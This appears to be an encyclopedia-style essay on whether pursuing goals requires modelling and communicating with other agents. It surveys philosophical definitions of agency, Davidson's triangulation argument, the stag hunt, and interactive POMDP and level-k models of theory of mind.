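# Whether pursuing goals requires modelling and communicating with other agents

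## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

In artificial intelligence, biology and philosophy, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People are agents, and so are dogs, companies and trading programs on most accounts. Nearly all of them act among other agents, whose actions help or hinder their own. According to one line of argument, a system that shares its world with others must understand them and learn to communicate with them to reach its goals, and agency itself grew out of that need. Critics reply that a system can have goals and pursue them without any social interaction.

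Two people who meet head-on in a narrow corridor, each wanting only to get to the far end, face a small version of the problem. They pass if they move to opposite walls, but if both pick the same wall, they block each other and have to try again. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, describe how such a meeting can continue even when both people want it to end. They sidestep the same way at the same moment. The corridor leaves few other moves open, so each probably tries another sidestep, and again they match. This keeps them face to face, which prompts more sidestepping. The loop ends when one of them tries something other than a sidestep, such as inviting the other to go first.

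One could say that the two walkers lacked a good guess about each other, a signal, or just a rule such as keeping to the right. Before the other came into view, each already wanted to reach the far end. The dispute is partly about whether a creature that had never dealt with others could want such a thing.

### Five premises and a reply

The argument has five steps:

1. Among other agents, the result of an action depends on what the others do.
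2. So an agent must predict the others, and for that it must model them, which means holding information from which it can work out what they will do.
3. So it must also communicate with them.
4. This pressure to model and communicate is where agency comes from.
5. The same pressure brings emotion and cooperation with it.

Simple arithmetic makes premise 1 exact. Suppose one walker thinks the other will take the north wall with probability *p*. She then gets past with probability *p* if she goes south and 1 − *p* if she goes north. South is the better choice if *p* is above one half, north is better if it is below, and at exactly one half she has no reason to prefer either. The corridor, her legs and her wish to get through are the same in all three cases, which differ only in a fact about the other person.

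Claims close to premises 2 and 3 are standard in textbooks. O'Reilly's *Multiple Agents*, a chapter on the subject, turns to agents that anticipate one another, after assuming that a single agent could ignore the effects of others or cope by reacting to them. It says that an agent needs methods for modelling another agent in order to predict it, and that an agent may also want to affect what others do in the service of its own goals. The argument makes a stronger claim when it says "must". The fact that a result depends on someone else's choice does not show that an agent has to predict that choice. A defender needs to show that no simpler way of coping will work. The step to communication needs similar support, because an agent that predicts the others well might not need to tell them anything.

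Premise 4 shifts the subject from what an agent needs to how agents came to exist. It resembles the social brain hypothesis, which the entry on theory of mind in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as the view that evolutionary gains in social cognition drove wider advances in hominid intelligence. Premise 4 makes a stronger claim, because that hypothesis concerns how clever some animals became, and an animal can pursue food and shelter without being clever.

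According to the reply, other agents do affect results, but this does not establish what agency is or where it comes from. On this view, a system can have goals, and states that work as emotions do, without upbringing, company or goodwill. For example, a state that makes an animal stop feeding and run does the work of fear. Lacking one of these three conditions does not mean lacking the others. A creature might grow up untaught and later live in a crowd, or live in a crowd, understand its neighbours perfectly and use that skill to rob them. In a forum exchange between the two sides, Viteri stressed upbringing among family and peers in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, and Steven Byrnes answered that a child's drive to play comes from inside the child.

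The argument contains several claims, and the dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing them. The reply gives no reason to reject premise 2 on its own. Someone can hold that a solitary system has goals and also expect it to do badly at an auction.

### Performance, constitution and origin

The *performance claim* is that an agent among other agents must model or communicate with them to do well. The *constitution claim* is that relating to others is part of what it is to be an agent. The *origin claim* is that agency arose from modelling others, whether in evolution, an individual's development or a machine's training. Premises 2 and 3 amount to the performance claim, and premise 4 to the origin claim. The constitution claim is not in the list, but people can easily end up making it when they move from "agents need others" to "nothing could be an agent without others".

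Each of the three claims can be true when the other two are false. Take a program that bids in a sealed-bid auction, where each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays the amount they bid. A programmer wrote the program and gave it the goal of buying a certain lot for as little as possible. If it loses or overpays unless it estimates the other bids, the performance claim is true of it. But its agency did not come from modelling anyone, and it would still be an agent if there were no other bidders.

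The constitution claim can be illustrated by debt. A debtor, by definition, owes money to someone. If being an agent likewise consists partly in being answerable to somebody, then a caretaker who maintains the paths on an empty island is an agent partly because they answer to an owner on the mainland. But the caretaker can keep the paths clear without predicting the owner's behaviour or communicating with the owner, and may have learned to plan by dealing with weather and stone.

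Suppose a woman first learned to look ahead as a child, by guessing what her older brothers would do next. She now shops in a supermarket with fixed prices. Other customers affect those prices, but she does as well as she can by reading the labels, without thinking about anyone else in the shop. If everyone else vanished, she would still have aims and act on them. In this case, the origin claim is true and the others are false.

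Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, draws a similar distinction about personal autonomy. On causally relational accounts, relationships help a person develop autonomy and continue to exercise it. On constitutively relational accounts, a person's social environment or standing is part of what autonomy consists in. For agency, it is better to separate the development and continuing exercise that causal accounts group together, since development resembles the origin claim and exercise is nearer to the performance claim.

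Cognitive scientists disagree about how many roles social interaction can play. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish three. Roughly, interaction may influence a person's understanding of others (contextual), be a condition for it (enabling) or be part of it (constitutive). They hold that interaction can even replace mechanisms inside the individual. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, finds problems with this taxonomy and proposes a mechanistic account instead. Their dispute is about understanding other people, which is narrower than agency, so resolving it either way would not settle the constitution claim.

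Biologists distinguish why a trait arose from why it persists, because the reasons can differ. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) note that a common definition of adaptation depends on a trait's history, whereas their own definition of cooperation also considers the selection that maintains it. They suspect that the difference is unimportant in most real cases, but name the evolution and maintenance of sex as a field where it matters. It also matters here, because if modelling other agents is useful today, that is weak evidence that agency began with such modelling.

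### The terms

Textbook definitions of *agent* are broad. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, call an agent something that acts in an environment. An earlier edition of their textbook, artint.info's *foundations of computational agents*, gives examples ranging from worms and thermostats to companies and countries. The first edition, in artint.info's *2.1 Agents*, counts even wind and gravity as agents. It then distinguishes *purposive* agents, which prefer some states of the world and act to reach them, from the rest, which it groups together as "nature".

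From here on, "agent" means roughly what they call a "purposive agent", a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others and adjusts when it falls short. A thermostat arguably meets this definition, but the wind does not. The definition leaves out other agents because including them would make the constitution claim true by definition.

A *peer* is another agent in the same environment whose actions affect the first agent's results and who may respond to it. Peers need not be friendly or equally able. Being a peer also requires less than social interaction as De Jaegher and Di Paolo define it, in which the participants actively regulate their contact with each other and both keep their autonomy. In that sense, people who warm one another at a crowded bus stop are not interacting socially, nor are two people who collide in the street until one of them starts to manage what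 happens next. A *multi-agent environment* is any setting in which the result of one agent's action depends on what other agents do, including a market full of strangers.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Someone meeting another walker in a corridor could follow the policy "always keep right", which uses no information about the other walker, or "go to the side she is not leaning towards", which does.

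A *model of a peer* is information that allows one to predict the peer's behaviour. Some models are simpler than others. A man who knows that his neighbour leaves at eight has a simple one. If he expects her to leave an hour late today because she wrongly believes that the clocks have gone back, he is using a *theory of mind*, a model that predicts others' behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires or intentions to them. The phrase comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly and because inferring them makes it possible to make predictions. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes it as an everyday ability to understand how mental states shape our own and other people's actions.

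*Communication* is behaviour that changes what a receiver does by carrying information, and that exists because it has this effect. A wolf can learn from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey, but the limp is not communication, because the deer does not limp in order to inform wolves. The entry on signalling in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the limp as a *cue* and keeps the word *signal* for acts whose function is to alter the behaviour of others to the sender's benefit. In the corridor, a walker who happens to lean left gives a cue, and one who holds out a hand to say "after you" sends a signal. Individual learning and social transmission can preserve signals that work, as genes can. Communication can also be dishonest. Someone might point to the toaster to help a friend find lost keys, or to distract the friend from an accomplice who is stealing them.

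*Socialisation* is lasting change in an agent's behaviour, norms or aims through interaction with others. A child learning to wait in a queue is an example. The two walkers probably have not been socialised, even if they signalled to each other, because the encounter barely changes either of them.

*Cooperation* is acting for a joint benefit or for another's benefit, at a possible cost to oneself. West and colleagues count a behaviour as cooperation only if selection favoured it at least partly because it benefits the recipient. An elephant that drops dung benefits dung beetles, but this is not cooperation by their definition. Nor is it cooperation when two species of bacteria merely feed on each other's waste, although both gain. If one species evolved to produce more waste because a better-fed partner returns more food, the extra production would count as cooperation, even though the producer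 also benefits.

### Others as nature and others as agents

Poole and Mackworth distinguish two kinds of reasoning in *1.5 Agent Design Space*, a section of the third edition of their textbook on artint.info. In *single-agent reasoning*, an agent assumes either that there are no other agents or that all the others are part of nature and have no purposes. In *multi-agent reasoning*, it takes the other agents' reasoning into account. They treat strict contests, in which one side's win is the other's loss, as a separate and simpler case because the agent doesn't need to cooperate or coordinate.

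An agent that treats others as part of nature can still learn about them and predict what they will do. The textbook at artint.info lists several things a delivery robot has to learn, including how slippery a floor is given its shine, where each person tends to be at different times of day, and when people will ask for coffee. The robot could store all of this in the same way. It would then predict people as a farmer predicts rain, assuming that they will not change what they do in response to its actions. According to the textbook, single-agent reasoning is reasonable when that assumption holds.

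An agent uses multi-agent reasoning when the goals or preferences of other intelligent agents depend partly on what it does, or when it has to communicate with them. Reasoning is harder in these cases because other agents may try to trick the agent and can exploit a fixed routine, so it is often best to act at random. Even agents with a common goal have to coordinate. But the possible gains are large. Automated cars that coordinated could travel in a convoy a centimetre apart instead of three vehicle lengths, which would cut wind drag and fit far more traffic on the road.

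Which kind of reasoning fits can depend on the task and can change over time. According to the first edition at artint.info, treating a dog as having purposes is a modelling assumption that suits some applications and not others. The delivery robot may do well for weeks by treating the people in its corridors as moving obstacles and stopping whenever one is in the way. But if some children notice that it always stops, they can hold it in the corridor for as long as they like, and its record of where people usually stand no longer predicts where the children will stand.

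## What a system needs in order to have goals

The delivery robot has the goal of delivering coffee whether or not children are standing in its way. This seems to count against the constitution claim that relating to others is part of being an agent. But the robot works for people, and a defender of the claim could say that its goals are really those people's goals.

Four simpler cases involve no peers: a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, a program that solves sliding-tile puzzles, and an imaginary castaway who has lived alone on an island since she was a baby. A real baby would die without care, but suppose she survived by luck, has never met another person, and now builds fish traps and repairs them when fish escape. Philosophers and scientists define agency in several ways. We can check which of these four each definition counts as agents, and whether it mentions other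 agents.

### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives an early definition of purpose that covers both animals and machines. Behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, although people build clocks for a purpose, because its movement leads to no final condition. The paper focuses mainly on purposeful behaviour that uses *negative feedback*, where the gap between the present state and the goal controls what happens next, as in a torpedo that seeks its target.

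Rosenblueth and colleagues' description also fits some failures to reach a goal. If a light-seeking machine overshoots every time it corrects its course, its swings can grow until it misses the light. They saw a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients show no obvious problem at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely and the water spills.

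The thermostat passes this test, since the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature switches the heating on and off. So does the bacterium, which resembles their example of an amoeba following a source. The castaway passes whenever she checks a trap and mends it. The puzzle program passes if it compares the board with the solved arrangement as it goes. If it works out every move in advance and plays them without looking, it is more like a frog striking at a fly, which strikes too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. They counted such a strike as purposeful but not guided by feedback.

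The "other object" in this definition can be another agent, as when a cat runs towards the place where a mouse is about to be, or an inanimate object such as a lamp. They treated prediction as optional, found in the cat but not in the amoeba. On their account, a system can therefore have a purpose without predicting anything, including what another agent will do. Their scheme is a classification rather than a history, so it leaves the origin claim open.

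### Whose goal is it?

Many people will feel that the thermostat has got off too lightly. The householder wants a warm room, and the thermostat is just part of how she gets one. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, built a definition that takes this worry seriously. It has three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell makes and repairs its own membrane.
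- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system at least sometimes changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. A diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall in nearly the same way, but the diver's own muscles brought the fall about.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates these changes by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's body, but they do not serve any norm of the patient's.

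Their model agent is a bacterium. It steers by changing how its flagella rotate, and the chemical processes that keep it alive depend on where it ends up. It has very little information to steer by. An observer sees a gradient across space, but the bacterium detects only a concentration that rises and falls over time.

The castaway also passes. The thermostat and the puzzle program presumably fail, for the reason Barandiaran and colleagues give about most robots. People call these robots agents because their parts form a cohesive whole and because a designer or observer judges how well they perform. Nothing happens to the puzzle program if it never solves another puzzle. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, however, and a machine could qualify if its activity kept it going in the right way.

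The presence of other agents does not help a system satisfy the requirements for having goals. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the mother regulates the exchange, so the kitten is not the agent in it.

They also argue against the idea that agents depend on others for their identity. If a system counted as an individual only because another agent picked it out, that agent would need a third to pick it out, and so on without end. This argument works against a chain of agents, but a defender of the constitution claim could reply that two agents might make each other agents. In a footnote, they allow that the development and evolution of agency may depend heavily on a community of other agents. Barandiaran's later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, up to human autonomy.

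### Making plans

Humans, unlike bacteria, decide in advance what to do later, and the American philosopher Michael Bratman thinks much of what is distinctive about human agency lies in this planning. On his account, an intention differs from a strong desire because it settles the question of what to do. Someone who intends to visit her aunt on Friday stops weighing up whether to go, reconsiders only if she has a reason, and can choose a train later. Her plans also have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Planning is useful because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do today with their own later actions and those of other people.

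Coordinating with other people is only one reason to plan. The castaway might decide in the dry season to store fish for the storms, then work out that she needs a drying rack and wood to build it. She is coordinating only with her future self. Even if people ordinarily learn to plan from others, as some social accounts of the self hold, that would only explain how they come to plan.

The thermostat and the bacterium don't plan. The puzzle program plans in a limited sense, since it can find a sequence of moves and carry it out, but it may be unable to leave a step open or reconsider one. Planning is therefore a poor test for agency in general. Philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, and Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary kinds of agency.

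### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from a person trying to predict what a system will do. The person takes the *intentional stance*, which Dennett summarised in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), by attributing beliefs and desires to the system and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. Any system, "whatever its innards", is an intentional system if one can predict and explain its performance this way.

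This test is easy to pass. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett sometimes applied the intentional stance even to a thermostat. You can predict a thermostat by saying it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, although anyone who knows how it works can predict it without these words. The stance also works for the bacterium, the puzzle program and the castaway.

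This definition refers to an interpreter, but that doesn't make agency social, because the definition probably doesn't need an actual interpreter. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines a Martian who tracks every physical detail of human life without using ideas such as belief and desire. An Earthling uses those ideas to make a prediction, and it comes true despite all the twists in the physical story. To someone without this intentional strategy, the Earthling's success would look like a marvel. Dennett explains it by saying that human affairs contain robust patterns, which talk of beliefs and desires describes. Such patterns can exist when nobody is looking, just as the castaway goes on mending her traps whether or not a ship passes.

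Even if an agent needed an actual interpreter to have goals, it would not have to interpret anyone in return. A tree is climbable only in relation to animals that climb, but the tree doesn't have to climb anything. Likewise, people can predict what a thermostat will do even though it makes no predictions about them.

The verdicts on the four cases are as follows:

| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Puzzle program | Castaway |
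|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks the board as it goes | Yes |
| Individuality, asymmetry and normativity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Planning | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Intentional stance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions differ on whether a goal must be the system's own and whether an agent must be able to plan. The first question determines whether the thermostat and the program count as having goals, and a planning requirement excludes the bacterium. No definition requires an agent to deal with peers, and the castaway qualifies under all of them.

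But she passed easily because the description of her already included wants and beliefs. She wants fish, and she believes the trap has a hole in it. A defender of the constitution claim can say that someone who had always been alone could have neither wants nor beliefs.

### Davidson's argument that thought needs company

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held this view for decades. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, collected the essays in which he defended it. In "Rational Animals", the argument has three premises:

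1. Desires, intentions and other such attitudes require a background of beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

He concluded that only creatures that communicate have any beliefs, desires or intentions, which is what he meant by "rational". He also held that to act intentionally is to act from beliefs and desires, so his conclusion applies to intentional action too.

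To support the premise that a belief requires a background of other beliefs, Davidson discussed a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He added that a creature can't believe something about a tree, as a tree, without many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

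The next step in the argument goes from having beliefs to having the concept of belief, and it depends on surprise. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds none. To be surprised, he has to notice that his belief was false, and that is a belief about a belief. A noise could startle him even if he had no beliefs. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge", Davidson contrasts surprise with the behaviour of a sunflower that turns towards a lamp as if it were the sun. We can say the sunflower has made a mistake, but it cannot think that it has. The same is true of a thermostat that turns off the heating in a freezing room because someone has put a candle under it, since feedback control corrects errors without requiring a concept of error.

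Talking to someone would be enough to give a creature the idea of an objective world. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is in a pocket must be thinking about the same coin and the same pocket, and each must understand that there is a fact either of them could be wrong about. But Davidson's argument also requires that communication be the only source of the idea, and he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He offered an analogy instead of a proof. A person who could never move from one spot could tell in which direction many things lay but not how far away they were. To find the distance, she would need a second viewpoint and a baseline between the two. Davidson suggested that for the idea of an objective world, the second viewpoint is another creature and the baseline is language. He called this *triangulation*.

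His later essays also use triangulation to explain what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell salivates when the bell rings. One could say that it responds to the bell, the vibrating air near its ears or the firing of its nerves, since each causes its response. People say "the bell" because they themselves notice bells and group them together. When a child learns to say "table", her teacher sees the table too, and lines traced from each of them back through the causes of their responses meet at the table. Davidson argued that without a second creature, nothing settles which cause the response is about, so the response does not express a thought about anything.

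If Davidson is right, the castaway has no beliefs, and therefore no desires or intentions, and her trap-mending is a very elaborate version of the sunflower's turning. In "The Second Person", he denied that a Robinson Crusoe who had never communicated with anyone could speak a language, and he extended the argument to thought in general. This is a much better case for the constitution claim than the intentional stance provides, because Davidson's thinkers have to interpret each other, while Dennett's agent only has to be open to interpretation. Two thinkers who interpret each other also form the circle of two that the regress argument failed to exclude.

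### Infants, dogs and a lonely metalworker

*Communication and Rational Responsiveness* (2007) identifies two controversial premises in this argument: that thought requires the concept of objectivity, and that having this concept requires linguistic communication with at least one other creature.

Infants are a difficulty for both. A baby reaches for a toy and protests when somebody takes it away, long before she can discuss whether anyone's belief is false. Davidson replied that a week-old infant is no more rational than a snail, and that thought arrives later. He admitted that he could not describe the stages in between, because we have one vocabulary for mindless nature and another for thought, but none for half-formed minds. This admission is awkward for him, because if a child can be partway to having beliefs, she can presumably be partway to having desires before she can talk. Infants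 are therefore evidence that goals do not need language. But they do little to show that the castaway could have goals, because a baby has people around her who react to her and to the same toys, and on Davidson's account this wordless kind of triangulation comes before thought and makes it possible.

Roskies places the question of whether animals have beliefs and desires in a long tradition of supposed divides between humans and other animals, such as the claims that only humans have souls, laugh, play or are rational. People explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and often have no better method. Davidson's answer was that a useful explanation can be false. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might reasonably say that one wanted to destroy an aeroplane. In fact its builders had that desire, and the missile moves as it does because of them. This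 is almost the same machine as the torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues called intrinsically purposeful. But the comparison with animals is weak, because no engineer designed wolves out of a desire to catch deer. Davidson conceded part of this, acknowledging that animals behave in far more varied ways than missiles do and that we often lack a better explanation for what they do.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, uses one of Davidson's own comparisons to argue against him. The same temperature can be described as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and having two descriptions doesn't mean there is no temperature. Human concepts may likewise draw finer distinctions than a dog's beliefs do, so that several descriptions of its belief fit equally well. That would explain why the question about the oldest tree in sight has no good answer, and the dog would still have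 a belief.

A story by Donald Weiss, which Davidson retells, is a better test for the castaway. Arthur, a creature from another planet, hatches on Earth and never meets anyone, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. He usually softens metal in a fire and hammers it, but one day this fails with a new metal. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, then he had beliefs. To keep his conclusion, Davidson therefore has to deny that Arthur was surprised, however he appeared to the people watching.

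Ludwig explains how a solitary thinker might acquire the idea of error. She thinks she sees a man on a hillside, then walks closer and finds a small withered tree. Men do not turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. Her earlier and later views differ, much as two people's views might, and she can explain the difference by supposing that she was wrong before.

A supporter of Davidson could reply that this walker already has the concept of belief, since a creature without it might just switch from one response to another, as a thermostat does. But when one creature reacts and another doesn't, each can also adjust without any thought of having been wrong. Davidson described monkeys that have different calls for snakes, eagles and lions and respond correctly to them, and he denied that they have beliefs. So a mismatch between two creatures is not enough either. Language has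 to make the difference, and he gave no proof that nothing else could.

Montminy (2003) argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be able to triangulate with others, not that she must have done so. The castaway might then have thoughts because she could triangulate with a visitor, even if no visitor ever came. Davidson's answer is that the content of a thought depends on what has actually caused thoughts like it, so an unused ability would not determine the content of her thoughts.

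That answer assumes that a second person settles which cause matters, but Ludwig doubts this. Two people watching the news on television both cry out. Their cries share several causes, including the light from the screen, the signal, the studio and the distant event being reported. If one viewer's cry doesn't settle which of these causes the thought is about, adding the second viewer's cry doesn't settle it either.

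Even if all these objections failed, Davidson's argument would show only that relating to others is part of being a thinker, an agent that acts on beliefs it knows could be false. Davidson allowed that a creature without thoughts can tell shapes and colours apart, learn to get more food and apply what it has learned to new cases. Such a creature acts to bring about some outcomes and adjusts when it falls short, so it is still an agent on the definition adopted at the start, as is the bacterium.

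### Agency and theory of mind as separate conditions

Recent work on AI tends to treat understanding others as an addition to agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings and itself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. None of the seven involves another agent. The paper lists theory of mind, communication and joint planning separately, as capacities of more sophisticated agency.

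Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, argues that a person must have agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. A system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and that it adapts robustly across a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. The second requirement makes this stricter than the intentional stance alone. A program that adapts only within chess or Go might not meet it, and the puzzle program would fall further short. Such programs lack range, which they could in principle gain from more kinds of solitary task. Ward requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, only for personhood. On this account, a system can have agency without interpreting others as having beliefs and goals.

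Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a coral reef to anchor itself. The larva is evidence that a system can meet one of the two conditions without the other, which listing them separately does not prove.

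## What counts as modelling another agent

Premise 2, that an agent must model its peers, is very easy to satisfy if a simple record of a peer's habits, such as notches on a stick, counts as a model. It is much harder to satisfy if the agent has to work out what the peer wants and believes.

### Four ways to treat a hunting partner

In the *stag hunt*, a game from game theory, two hunters, Ada and Ben, each choose every morning whether to hunt stag or hare, without consulting each other. A hunter who goes for hare earns 3 whatever the other does. If both go for stag, each earns 4, but a hunter who goes for stag alone earns 0.

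Suppose Ben hunts stag with probability *q*. Hunting stag then earns Ada 4*q* on average, and hunting hare earns her 3. Her *best response*, the policy that earns her the most given what Ben does, is to hunt stag if *q* is above 3/4 and hare if it is below.

At the lowest level, Ada keeps no record of Ben and treats his effect on her catch as noise. Hunting stag sometimes brings her 4 and sometimes nothing, and she compares the average with 3. If Ben's habits are steady, that average settles near 4*q* and she ends up choosing correctly. Many learning rules ignore other agents in this way.

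She could instead assume that Ben acts from habit and count what he does. If he has hunted stag on 17 of the last 20 mornings, she estimates *q* at 0.85, expects 3.4 from stag and hunts it. If he has done so on only 12, she expects 2.4 and stays with hare. Game theorists call this rule *fictitious play*. The count is a model of Ben, although it contains nothing about his mind. It also has uses that the average lacks. Ada can add to it on mornings when she hunted hare herself, provided she sees what Ben did, and if hares become scarce and earn her only 2, she can reuse the same count with the new payoff.

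Ada's count fails on the morning after a neighbour tells Ben that the herd has left the valley, because it still stands at 0.85. If she knows what Ben heard, and that he would rather eat than go home empty-handed, she can predict that he will hunt hare. She is then using a theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that such a theory has to explain people's actions as well as predict them, and that only such a theory has the potential to cope with rare situations. He leaves open how a theory learned from observation could cover cases that nobody has observed. Ada can probably cover this one because she has often seen people act on news, even if she has never seen Ben act on this news.

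Finally, Ben may be keeping a count of Ada. Say he has seen her hunt stag on 7 of 10 mornings. That is below 3/4, so he hunts hare, and if she only reacts to his habits she will hunt hare too, and they will both go on earning 3. But Ada can change his count. If she goes for stag on the next three mornings, it rises to 10 in 13, which is just above 3/4, and on the fourth morning he joins her. (After two it stands at exactly 3/4, where I assume nothing more than that he sticks with hare.)

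 Those three mornings cost her 9 in lost hares, and she earns it back at 1 a morning once they hunt together.

For this plan, Ada has to know that Ben's choices depend on hers. She doesn't strictly need to think of him as having beliefs, because a rule such as "he joins in once I have hunted stag on more than three mornings in four" is enough. So an agent can take account of a peer that models it without attributing a mind to that peer.

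Machine learning researchers draw similar distinctions. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms into five groups by how they handle other agents whose behaviour changes. The first group ignores the other agents, and the second forgets old observations, as Ada would if she counted only the last ten mornings. The third prepares responses to particular kinds of agent, the fourth learns models of the other agents, and the fifth uses theory of mind, assuming that the other agents are reasoning about it too.

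### Models inside models

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, put these levels into one mathematical framework, the *interactive POMDP*. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and uses them to choose its actions. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about the other agent, so it assigns a probability to each combination of a world state and a model of the other agent.

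Some of these models are *subintentional*, such as fictitious play or a model that gives all the peer's actions equal probability. *Intentional* models attribute beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the peer. The framework treats both agents as autonomous, meaning that neither can observe or directly alter the other's model. Ada can influence what Ben expects of her only by doing things he might notice.

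In one example game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100, and finding the gold earns 10. An agent can also pay 1 to listen for a growl, which comes from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. After a second growl on the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to about 97%, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7.

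In the two-agent version, a second agent listens at the same doors. Whenever either agent opens one, the game places the tiger at random again, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. A creak suggests that the other agent has opened a door, but creaks are unreliable. To judge whether a faint creak was real, the first agent can consider what the second probably believes. The second agent is unlikely to have opened a door after hearing one growl, but may well have after hearing two from the same side. After each step, the first agent has to work out, for each of its models of the second agent, what that agent would have done, how that would have changed the world, and what the agent would have heard and concluded from it.

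But the peer may be doing the same. Ada's model of Ben then contains Ben's model of Ada, which contains a further model of Ben, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress by numbering the levels. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the peer's actions as noise. An agent at level 1 has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the peer, and an agent at level 2 considers level-1 models. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) gives the rule compactly as

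IS(*i*, *l*) = *S* × M(*j*, *l* − 1)

where IS(*i*, *l*) is the set of things that agent *i* is uncertain about at level *l*, *S* is the set of physical states, and M(*j*, *l* − 1) is the set of models of agent *j* one level down. Each extra level is expensive. With *M* models to consider at every level, reaching level *l* means solving on the order of *M* to the power *l* ordinary problems.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, use a cut-off that requires less computation. An agent at level 0 acts at random or follows some obvious rule. In the simpler of their two versions, an agent at each higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below it and plays the best response to that. The agent also estimates how deeply its peers reason on average and updates the estimate as it watches them. If it starts with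 an average of 1, weighted as though it came from two rounds, and then sees a peer play at levels 2, 2 and 1, the new estimate is (2 + 5) / (2 + 3) = 1.4.

It can be hard to tell a peer's level from its behaviour. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose a level-0 player always plays rock. Level 1 then plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock again. A player who keeps playing rock could therefore have no model of anyone or three layers of models.

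Both cut-offs end in an agent that models no other agent but still has beliefs about the world or a rule to act on. So the mathematics of modelling others doesn't require every agent to do it. This doesn't refute the constitution claim, because the bottom level is there to make the calculation easier.

### Predicting a peer and adapting to it

Ada gains nothing from an accurate count of Ben's habits if she never acts on it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore separate *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict others, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt to them. They use "theory of mind" broadly enough to include predicting a peer's actions without any idea of the peer's mental states.

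They measure the literal kind by a loss:

*D*(φ(*a*), φ(*â*))

Here *a* is the sequence of actions that the peer takes over *T* rounds and *â* is the sequence that the agent predicted. The function φ picks out what the agent is supposed to predict, which may be the actions themselves or something behind them, such as an intention, and *D* measures how far apart the two results are. For the functional kind they use *regret*, which is how much more the agent would have earned had it acted differently:

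Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over rounds *t* = 1 to *T*

where *r*ₜ is what the agent earned in round *t* and *b*ₜ is what the best response to this peer would have earned. The agent's predictions do not appear in the second formula at all.

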